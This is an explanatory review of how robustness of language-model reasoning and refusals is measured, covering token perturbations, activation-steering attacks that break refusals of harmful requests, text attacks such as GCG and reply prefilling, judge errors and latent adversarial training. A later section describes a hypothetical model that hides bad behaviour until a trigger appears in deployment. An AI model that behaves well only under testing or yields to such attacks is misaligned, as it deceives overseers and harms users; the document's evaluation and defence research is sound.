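Jiang and colleagues deliberately ask the model for its answer before its explanation. This lets them test the explanation separately, because an explanation that follows the answer can't have caused it. In the first version of their paper, they report that when a model reasons first, wrong reasoning is very likely to make the answer wrong too. They add that people also ask for explanations of answers they already have. For example, students with an answer key ask how to reach the answer, and patients ask a chatbot to explain a diagnosis.

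This is a good defence of MATCHA as a test of after-the-fact explanations, but it doesn't support the broader hypothesis. If wrong reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer when the model reasons before answering, then reasoning and answer are connected in the case that matters most for solving problems. MATCHA also doesn't really hold the answer fixed. In the final check, the model answers the perturbed question from scratch, which is why so many answers go wrong. A cleaner test would supply the correct answer and ask only for an explanation.

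Whether models reason before or after answering also affects the reasons they give. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models given moral dilemmas appealed more to duties when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences when they justified a decision already made. An explanation written after the answer is therefore an imperfect substitute for reasoning written before it.

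It would be a better substitute if models had already settled on an answer before they began reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of this in five Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tried to predict the final answer to yes-or-no questions from the residual stream just before the reasoning began. They measured the probability that a random "yes" case scored higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 means guessing. This probability was at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

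Cox and colleagues also changed the models' activations during reasoning by adding the direction that predicted the answer. This flipped answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to that direction. The reasoning sometimes included false claims that fit the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. When a model can answer a question at once, the reasoning it writes first may well be a justification for an answer already reached. But different reasoning may still change the answer. On the anachronism questions, replacing the chain of thought with a misleading one changed more than half of the correct answers for every model.

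On maths problems, models seem to rarely settle on their final answer early while generating their reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found this in fewer than 5% of cases. But when a chain of thought already contained a stated answer, models tended to follow that answer.

A stated answer may similarly influence the explanation in MATCHA's format, where the answer comes first. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly gives $21.95 as the total of two prices. Its explanation then miscalculates the total as $21.98 and incorrectly rounds that to the nearest cent as $21.95. The stated answer has distorted the explanation, which couldn't have happened this way if the model had done the sum first.

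Evidence on whether reasoning and answers fail together is mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to a prompt lower the quality of reasoning, and that correct answers are associated with better reasoning on all its benchmarks. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, report that answers are often causally independent of the chain of thought, even when it looks careful. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), every researcher interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially about smaller open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

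### Deciding that the reasoning is wrong

GPT-3.5 Turbo judges whether the model's new explanation is right or wrong, using the original explanation as a reference. Its instructions are to consider logic, arithmetic, facts and how much the two explanations differ, to ignore text that belongs to another question, and not to penalise a model for checking its own work. A separate calculator program catches most arithmetic errors.

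MATCHA checks that the original answer is right but not that the original reasoning is, so the reasoning it uses as a reference may be faulty. Models reach correct answers by bad reasoning even without an attack. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects such solutions to olympiad maths problems, and its human annotators attribute most of the flaws to logical fallacies and guessing. Working out how many of MATCHA's successes the perturbation caused would require a count of the faulty explanations that a model writes for unperturbed questions.

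For the revised version, Jiang and colleagues had people check 50 of the judge's verdicts on each dataset. People agreed with 74% of them on SingleEq, 88% on GSM8K and 78% on StrategyQA. The 26% disagreement on SingleEq is larger than any success rate there. In the token tests, the judge rejected at most 17% of the SingleEq explanations that came with a right answer. If the 50 verdicts were typical, it must also have accepted some explanations that people considered wrong, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than reported.

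Some of the judge's verdicts are odd. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly divides five cups of flour by two loaves to get 2.5 cups, remarks that the question seems to contain a typo, and moves on to the worked examples from its prompt. The judge rated the explanation wrong, although it was instructed to ignore text about other questions.

The check on the final answer isn't reliable either. Two of the 11 successful attacks that Jiang and colleagues print in full have wrong answers that were counted as correct. A dog owner who gave away 7 puppies and kept 5 must have started with 12, but Llama 3 8B answers 15 and then correctly works out 12 in its explanation. The average of three 4-inch heels and three 2-inch heels is 3, but Zephyr answers 3.2.

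**Does the question stay the same?** People also compared 50 perturbed questions from each dataset with the originals, and judged that the meaning was preserved in 98% of cases on SingleEq, 94% on GSM8K and 88% on StrategyQA. But a reader who knows the original can easily skip over nonsense in the perturbed version. Random insertion can also split a number. In one question it turned "48 doughnuts" into "4 preferred8 doughnuts", and the model then reasoned about 4 doughnuts. The published algorithm applies its automatic meaning check only to replacements, so a question altered by random insertion can count as a success without passing the check.

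The paper's main illustration shows how hard these cases are to judge. Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, so the total is 16. MATCHA inserted several tokens, which changed the last part of the list to "amps-bal and Jessica has 2 blue balloons". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 16, but its explanation treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with another 2 balloons and arrived at 18.

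Jiang and colleagues count this as a correct answer with wrong reasoning. But the altered sentence seems to mention a fourth owner, and if each of the last two has 2 balloons, the correct total is 18. On that reading, the explanation fits the altered text but the answer doesn't. The model also detected that 18 didn't match its earlier answer and began to reread the question. A model that reasoned first could have done this before giving a total.

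## How is robustness scored, and what can distort the score?

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 maths problems, and a search then breaks 45 of those 60 answers. The model's robust accuracy is 15%, the share of all problems that it still answers correctly after the search has done its worst. The attack success rate is 75%, because the search broke 45 of 60 correct answers. If the search never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then

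robust accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The success rate should leave out the 40 problems that the model got wrong before the search. A tester who counted every wrong answer after the search would report 85%, and 40 of those percentage points would come from errors the search didn't cause. Counted that way, the search would have a 100% success rate on a model that can't do arithmetic at all.

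Robust accuracy and success rate can give different impressions of the same models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, three-token prefixes left CODI and RoT with about 8% accuracy each, but CODI had started higher, so the search made about 86% of its correct answers wrong, compared with 67% of RoT's. Robust accuracy is more useful for choosing a model to use, while the success rate measures how fragile a model's correct answers are. Success rates can still mislead because a weak model may have solved only the easiest problems, so the fairest comparison uses problems that both models solved.

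### From one score to a curve

Both scores depend on the perturbation budget ε. The smallest breaking perturbation is the length of the shortest δ that breaks a given answer. It has a separate value for each problem and doesn't depend on ε.

Suppose these lengths are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 3 for five correctly answered problems. A perfect search with ε = 0.3 breaks one answer and leaves 80% accuracy. With ε = 0.6 it leaves 40%, and with ε = 1 it leaves 20%. A plot of accuracy against ε shows all of this. As a single summary, the median (0.5) is safer than the mean, because the one answer with length 3 raises the mean from 0.5 to 1.0. The median can also be computed even if the search never breaks that answer.

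Two models' curves of accuracy against ε can cross. If one model keeps 80% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 10% at ε = 1, while another keeps 60% and 40%, a tester who reports only one ε can make either model look better. A second curve plots accuracy against the search budget at a fixed ε. If accuracy is still falling at the largest budget, the score depends partly on when the tester stopped the search.

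### Three success rates from one experiment

The Activation Steering Attack, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows how much the choice of score matters. The peer-reviewed version is *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The attack tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they reason correctly, but searching several layers for reasoning errors raises the same scoring problems.

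Gu and colleagues took the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They added a vector to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its reply, and repeated this for every layer. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each reply was harmful.

Let A(i, k) be 1 if the attack on request i succeeds at layer k, and 0 if it fails. For N requests, the study defines three rates:

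- Layer-wise rate at layer k = (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, k)
- Peak-layer rate = maxₖ (1/N) Σᵢ A(i, k)
- Max-layer rate = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ A(i, k)

The layer-wise rate is the share of requests that break at one particular layer, and the peak-layer rate is the highest of these shares. The max-layer rate is the share of requests that break at one or more layers. In this made-up example with four problems and three layers, 1 means that the attack succeeded:

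| Problem | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The layer-wise rates are 25%, 50% and 25%, so the peak-layer rate is 50%. This rate applies to an attacker who has to use the same layer for every problem. The max-layer rate is 75%, and it applies to an attacker who can try every layer on each problem and keep whichever works.

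The peak-layer rate is also biased upward, because the tester picks the layer with the highest rate after seeing the results. If 28 layers all had a true rate of 30% and were each measured on 100 requests with independent results, the highest measured rate would typically be about 39%. Choosing the layer on one set of problems and measuring its rate on another avoids this bias.

### Random and gradient-based vectors

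Gu and colleagues chose the added vector either at random or from the signs of the gradient. The table gives the success rates for both. "Base" models have not had the later training that teaches "Instruct" models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Max-layer, random | Max-layer, gradient | Peak-layer, random | Peak-layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
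| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The peak-layer rates show a clear benefit from the gradient in three of the four models. The max-layer rates could hardly show such a benefit, because random vectors already succeed on at least 89% of requests by that measure.

In the Llama base model, the gradient version did slightly worse at its best layer than random vectors did at theirs, but the difference is probably noise. When Gu and colleagues repeated the random attack with three different random seeds, the peak-layer rates were 66%, 60% and 55%. The gradient version's 64% falls within that range.

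For the Instruct version of the same model, the three seeds gave 42%, 56% and 65%. The gradient version therefore leads the random result in the table by 41 points, but leads the 65% seed by only 17. Because of this variation, Gu and colleagues used the same seed in all their main experiments. The results are therefore repeatable but still depend on one seed, so averaging over several would be better.

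The study also reports two different max-layer rates for random vectors on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, 89% in the comparison with gradients and 80% in the comparison between models, without explaining the difference. This 9-point gap is nearly as large as the gradient version's 11-point advantage.

A random baseline is fair only if it uses as many tries as the search. Gu and colleagues' gradient attack takes a single step, so one random vector per layer is a reasonable match. A search with 50 steps and five restarts produces 250 vectors. If the tester checks the model's answer with each one, the proper comparison is with the best of 250 random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and positions.

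### Successes that needed no attack

Before any attack, the judge rated 49% of the Llama base model's replies and 18% of the Instruct version's as harmful. The formulas divide by all 100 requests, so replies that were already harmful can count as successes. Random vectors gave peak-layer rates of 66% for the base model and 42% for the Instruct version, which makes the base model look much easier to break.

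If every request that needed no attack also counted as a success under attack, then the vectors broke 17 of the base model's 51 refusals (33%) and 24 of the Instruct model's 82 (29%). The gap between the models shrinks from 24 points to 4. When Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks for training and testing defences, they were stricter and included only cases where the original reply was safe.

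A high starting rate can also be a sign of badly chosen test cases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that models had answered 31% to 52% of the time without an attack. Some asked for things like tips on using dating apps, which no reasonable policy would forbid.

### Twenty-eight tries per problem

Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, so the max-layer rate gives the attacker 28 tries at each request. If every try had an 8% chance of success and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

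1 − (1 − 0.08)²⁸ ≈ 0.90

A model that withstands 92% of the attacks at each layer would then have a max-layer rate of about 90%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

Deeper models also give the attacker more tries. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, yet with random vectors the max-layer rate was 77% for the 70B model and 92% for the 8B Instruct model. The larger model's advantage per try is probably greater than these figures show.

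In practice, the tries are far from independent. Gu and colleagues mapped successes by request and layer and found that a request that broke at one layer was very likely to break at most later layers. Trying more layers therefore produces fewer new successes than the formula predicts. In Llama 2 13B Chat, random vectors succeeded on 23% of requests at the best layer and on 52% across all 40 layers.

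Gu and colleagues conclude that the weakness depends more on the request than on the layer. They may be right, but requests the model answers harmfully without an attack would produce the same pattern, because they would count as successful attacks at nearly every layer. Repeating the analysis on only the requests the model refuses without an attack would separate the two explanations.

### Was the shift minor?

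The abstract of the 2025 version attributes the unsafe replies to "minor latent shifts". This is hard to accept, since Gu and colleagues rescale each vector δ until it is as long as the activation h:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

Here μ is the mean of a vector's entries and σ is their standard deviation. For any vector with d entries, the sum of the squared entries is d(μ² + σ²), so

‖δ′‖² = d(μ(h)² + σ(h)²) = ‖h‖²

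The gradient version uses the same rescaling. If the mean of the entries is close to zero, a random δ′ is almost at right angles to h. The model then continues from a vector that is about 1.4 times as long as h and points about 45° away from it.

Gu and colleagues scaled their vectors from zero to full length when they plotted the loss, but they give success rates only for full length. Their results therefore don't show how small a change would break a refusal.

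A tester should report the size of the perturbation relative to the activation, ‖δ‖/‖h‖. Activations differ in length between models and often grow from layer to layer, so the same limit ε can allow a relatively large change in an early layer but only a small one in a late layer.

The size of the added vector matters even more in tests of reasoning. Gu and colleagues told their judge to count nonsense as safe unless it was harmful, so a vector large enough to garble the reply can lower the success rate. In arithmetic, a garbled reply is a wrong answer, so it counts as a success. A tester could reach 100% by adding a vector so large that the model stops producing sentences, without learning anything about its reasoning. Counting garbled replies separately would reveal when this happens.

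### When the judge is wrong

A program can check whether a final number is correct, but testers usually use another language model to judge harm or the quality of reasoning. Gu and colleagues compared three such judges with human labels on 100 replies from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. QwQ-32B agreed with the human labels on 79% of replies, DeepSeek-V3 on 69% and GPT-4 on 62%.

Even 79% agreement with people is not reassuring. The replies seem to have come from the model without an attack, and QwQ-32B rated 11% of the replies in that condition harmful. If that share was about right, a judge that called every reply safe would have agreed with people about 89% of the time.

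Let r be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average,

measured rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge still scores one model at 60% and the other at 46%, because it makes a different mix of errors on each model's replies.

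A tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for r:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives a confidence interval for it. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the correction lowers a measured rate of 45% to 36%. If the tester ran 100 attacks and estimated s and f from 50 human-labelled examples of each kind, the interval runs from about 16% to 53%.

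The correction can make a comparison less accurate if s and f differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. In maths, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but one judge's raw grades put them 4.6 points apart. In biology, using the same s and f for both models reversed the comparison, and the confidence interval made the wrong result look reliable. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before using the same correction for both.

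The score also depends on which judge is used. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same replies from two Llama models under a GCG attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable under one judge and Llama 3 under another, while a human annotator's labels showed little difference. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs, and some came from the scoring rule. On a five-point scale, counting only the top score as a success, instead of 3 and above, cut the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

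Repeated tries make false alarms much more likely. If a judge independently flags 2% of harmless replies by mistake, a set of 28 harmless replies will contain at least one false alarm 43% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in attacks that generate many replies and keep any that a judge flags. People labelled 6,642 flagged replies and, by the paper's counts, found only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

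The paper's main finding is that judges do little better than chance on attacked models. But people labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged. This left out the many obvious refusals, so the finding applies more to doubtful cases than to replies in general.

### When the model's answers vary

A model that samples its tokens can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose it solves a problem 80% of the time, and a tester asks ten times and counts the perturbation as successful if any answer is wrong. A perturbation that does nothing will then succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

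Counting only problems the model first answered correctly reduces the number of mistakes wrongly blamed on the perturbation, but doesn't eliminate them. If the model gets a problem wrong 20% of the time, it will still get it wrong on 20% of second attempts, even without the perturbation. Evaluators can correct for this by asking each problem the same number of times with and without the perturbation and comparing the error rates.

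Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that didn't account for how many replies each attack got per request. One attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the first got 392 replies per request and GCG got one. With 392 replies, even a 1% chance of success per reply gives at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies to each unaltered request from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. For 83% of requests, at least one reply counted as harmful.

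Always choosing the most likely token, known as greedy decoding, makes results repeatable but can hide failures that users would see. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that scoring a single greedy reply overstates robustness, and that sampling can change which model looks safest. The effect also appears outside refusals. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports higher attack success rates with sampling than with greedy decoding for models that generate sequences of moves.

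### One hundred requests are not many

The gradient attack succeeded on all 100 requests for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval,

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

gives 100% ± 0, as if the next request were certain to break too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for test sets with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

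One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The confidence interval is 96% to 100% for 100 successes out of 100, and 81% to 94% for the random attack's 89 out of 100. The peak-layer rates of 45% and 74% have intervals of 36% to 55% and 65% to 82%, so the gradient's advantage there is unlikely to be due to the choice of requests. For the Llama base model, the intervals around 69% and 64% overlap almost entirely.

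These intervals account only for chance in which requests were tested. They don't include variation between seeds, judge errors, or the gain from picking the best layer after testing. Testing more layers doesn't narrow them. Gu and colleagues count 43,200 samples across 12 models, but these come from the same 100 requests.

Both versions of the attack used the same requests, so a paired comparison would be more precise than two separate intervals. This would mean counting the requests that only the gradient version broke and those that only the random version broke.

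### What a comparable score has to state

Two scores are comparable only if they measure the same thing and their errors don't favour one side. A reader can check this if the tester states:

- how many problems the model first solved, and how many of those it still solved after the search;
- the size of the change relative to the activation, where the tester added it, and how many times;
- the steps, restarts and layers tried, and how the tester chose any layer reported on its own;
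- whether the model's answers were greedy or sampled, how many there were per problem, and whether one failure was enough;
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, with its error rates for each model tested;
- the results with no perturbation and with random vectors given the same number of tries;
- a confidence interval, and the variation between seeds.

A result for arithmetic might read: "The model solved 73 of 100 problems. We added one vector at layer 12, at the last token of the question, scaled to 5% of the activation's length. After 50 steps and five restarts, 41 of the 73 greedy answers were still correct (56%, interval 45% to 67%). The most damaging of 250 random vectors left 68 correct." A program can check the answers, so this test doesn't need a judge.

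Publishing the result for every problem, layer and seed also helps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that without such detailed records, researchers often cannot correct a misleading comparison afterwards. The records also let a reader who prefers another of these scores calculate it without running the search again.

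## Does a break in activation space predict failures on ordinary inputs?

In the arithmetic example above, adding vectors 5% as long as the activation broke 32 of 73 correct answers. But users send only text, and the search may have found those 32 failures in states that no text would produce. If so, they would not occur in ordinary use.

An activation state is realisable if some input text would produce it exactly. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations are almost never realisable. However, the proof also covers changes far too small to affect any answer, and it leaves open whether realisable states near a break fail too.

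Their experiments come closer to answering this. They steered three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, for example to stop them refusing harmful requests. They then tried to work back from the activations to a prompt by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This recovered the original prompt from unaltered activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they accepted the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model refused it as usual. The nearest text they found therefore didn't reproduce the failure, although the method considers only prompts of the original length.

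In another test, they preceded a new request with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, yet its activations had moved further from the steered ones. Text and steering can evidently cause the same failure through different activations. So a break in an unrealisable state may still point to a weakness that text can exploit, but doesn't prove one exists.

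### What a region without failures would prove

The usual reply to the objection is that activation states can be useful even if no input can produce them. Activation space can be pictured as a sheet of paper, where each point is a state and ink dots mark the states that inputs can produce. A circle surrounds the dot for "36+59=", and shading marks every state inside it where the model answers wrongly.

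A search may find activations that make the model fail but that no input produces, in which case no input will trigger that failure. If a region of activation space contains no failures, the model is safe on every input whose activations fall inside it, including questions nobody thought to test, and the tester doesn't need to know which inputs those are. Finding a failure therefore proves less about real inputs than showing that a region has none. However, a search that finds no failures isn't enough to show that.

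The argument works less well for arithmetic than for refusals. The dot for "36+58=" may lie close to the dot for "36+59=", and a model that answers 95 everywhere in the circle would get 36+58 wrong. The circle around an arithmetic question has to be small enough to leave out every question with a different answer. The circle around a harmful request can be larger, because a model should refuse the request whatever its details.

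A point in activation space has to represent the activations at all token positions, because later layers can use any of them. Rewording a question changes the activations at many positions and often changes the number of positions. A search that alters only one position therefore covers few rewordings, if any.

### From hidden triggers to a training method

This reply comes from research on models that might hide bad behaviour during testing. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger that builds on proposals by Paul Christiano, describes a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors were unknown. Testers can't write such an input, but someone might publish the factors once the model is in use. The post proposes letting testers work with a description of the input, such as "an input that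 contains the factors", instead of the input itself.

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) applied the idea to activations. If the model has an internal switch that the factors would flip, a tester can look for the switch and flip it directly. Jermyn suggested keeping the changes small, limiting them to perhaps 10% of a layer's activations, and avoiding the last few layers, where it is too easy to force any output.

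One commenter pointed out that a strict limit on each activation could prevent the tester from flipping the switch. The tester would then need many small changes in earlier layers, and finding them might be as hard as factoring the number.

Casper and colleagues developed latent adversarial training into a method that they tested on image and language models. At each training step, projected gradient descent finds a damaging δ for the current model, and the developer then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves correctly with δ in place. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that solve

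min_θ Σᵢ max L(θ, hᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where hᵢ is the activation for example i and yᵢ is the desired output. Casper and colleagues weren't trying to stop attackers who can edit activations. They wanted models to withstand inputs that nobody had foreseen, and they noted that some of the states they trained on were unreachable from real inputs.

### Did the training help against text?

The tests of this method covered harmful replies, hidden triggers and classification tasks, but not reasoning.

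Casper and colleagues got their clearest result with images. They compared training on perturbed activations with training on perturbed pixels, using 18 kinds of attack that neither had included. Activation training improved the area under a curve plotting robustness against ordinary accuracy by 68% more than pixel training did. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage against human-written attacks was only 1.1%. When they tried to remove hidden triggers they had planted in Llama 2 7B, activation training beat embedding training on one dataset and lost to it on another, and some settings made the triggers harder to remove.

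Sheshadri and colleagues found larger gains against text attacks on refusals. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B in percent. The last column adds perturbations of both embeddings and deeper activations to the refusal training:

| Text attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
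| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many harmful examples, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The perturbed training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test embedding perturbations alone on this model, so the table doesn't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed. By hand, they found prompts that still got past the trained model's refusals.

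Mishra and colleagues later compared the ordinary Llama 3 8B with a version that had gone through latent adversarial training. Forcing the reply to begin with "Here" made the ordinary model comply with 93% of harmful requests and the trained model with none. Steering made the ordinary model comply with 99% and the trained model with 91%. The trained model's vulnerability to steering therefore did not predict failure against this text attack.

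This shows that a model can become much safer against text attacks while remaining easy to break through its activations. It doesn't mean the training failed at what it was designed to do, because Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the positions in the request, while steering also changes every position in the reply.

More recent work has mostly tried to make the training more efficient. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that this training can need more than 150,000 examples and severely reduce a model's usefulness. It reports similar robustness from 1,000 times fewer examples by training on personality traits instead of harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that in this method, the perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement about itself, while training teaches it to disagree.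 *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes training more efficient by updating fewer of the model's parameters.

*Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* (ICML 2026) addresses reasoning, but it works with text. It compares a model's solutions to reworded versions of a question, finds the steps where wrong solutions diverge from correct ones, and trains the model on the kinds of rewording that cause the divergence.

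### Do the same models fail both ways?

Models that break easily in activation space might still tend to break more easily under text attacks, even if one trained model can be an exception. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that developers had trained to forget hazardous biology. It measured how much of the lost accuracy on biology questions each attack restored.

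Versions that recovered more knowledge when the researchers perturbed their embeddings or deeper activations also tended to recover more under the best of five text attacks. This is the most direct evidence that activation attacks can predict text failures. But 64 of the versions are eight snapshots from each of eight training methods, so the sample is much less varied than its size suggests.

The link was also weaker for a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the other researchers. Removing some of the model's weights, or training it further on harmless text, still predicted the results of that attack well. In a separate test of nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear relationship between tampering and text attacks, though this may be because they tested so few models.

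They also report that tampering gives a conservative estimate of the damage text can do, based on retraining the weights, which did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions. That finding doesn't carry over to activation searches, and comparisons between whole models don't show which questions a given model will get wrong.

### What ordinary rewording does inside a model

Rewording a question changes its activations too, and the new state is realisable by definition. Han and colleagues followed these changes through the layers for their 677 pairs of maths problems. For each model, they also took 60 problems that it got right originally and wrong after rewording, and tried to correct the error by restoring activations from the original question:

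| Model | Flips with new names | Flips with new number format | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

To see where the errors grew, they applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, as if each layer were the last. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a rough prediction of the next token at each layer. In Mistral, the original and reworded questions first led to different top predictions at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped, and at layer 11.6 when it didn't. The other two models showed the same pattern at later layers, with similar gaps.

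The difference then grew. In Mistral, rewording had changed the predictions about 1.7 times as much for flipped problems as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as much by the last layer. Part of this increase follows from how the groups were defined, since a problem counts as flipped only if its final answer changes. A better test is whether growth through the layers can identify the flips. In random pairs of one flipped and one stable problem, the measure of growth ranked the two correctly 68% of the time for Mistral, 59% for Llama and 56% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

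Errors that build up over many layers would also help explain why small activation changes can do so much damage. But the errors spread differently in different models. In Llama, Han and colleagues could usually correct the answer by restoring activations at one layer, which suggests that the error passes through a narrow part of the network. In Mistral and Qwen, it seems to travel by several routes. A new number format can also change how many tokens a question has, which makes positions harder to match, so some corrections may have failed because of the method.

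Adding the average difference between original and reworded activations back into the model corrected 12% of Llama's flips, 7% of Qwen's and 5% of Mistral's. Most of the flips therefore don't share a single direction that a tester could look for.

Failures on reworded problems aren't always failures of reasoning either. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that most such tests also involve knowledge, ambiguous wording or distracting details. A model that misreads "5 dollars" might do the sum correctly with the wrong number.

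### Recovering from a bad step

Even if a perturbation causes a wrong step, the model may correct it before giving its answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* by editing models' written reasoning. They used nine open models of up to 32 billion parameters and 600 competition maths problems that all nine had solved, and smaller sets of science and logic problems.

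They cut each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits:

- a correct next step written by another model;
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far;
- random characters scattered through the latest step;
- a paragraph from Wikipedia;
- a wrong next step;
- a false mathematical fact;
- the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

The model then finished the problem eight times, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five answers were right. Most models were robust on nearly all problems. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, recovered least often. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models still solved more than 99% of problems after five wrong steps when they had time to reason between the steps.

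Recovery depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model started it. When the reasoning was edited 30% of the way through, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% of problems when continuing its own reasoning and on 67% when continuing QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% when continuing the small model's reasoning. The large models are therefore robust mainly because they can correct errors, not because they write sturdier reasoning.

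Models often responded to an edit by expressing doubt, such as "Wait, that's not right". About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose after most edits but fell to about 8% after a paraphrase, which had removed many of the hesitations. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including those that introduced wrong steps. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an edit usually raised recovery by a few percentage points at most, but it raised recovery by 21 points when the edit was an unrelated opening near the start of the chain.

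Recovering often took much more text, which a test of final answers alone would not measure. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, the reasoning was on average more than three times its original length, though two models with extreme increases account for much of that. The median increase across the nine models was 158%. Inserting a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine.

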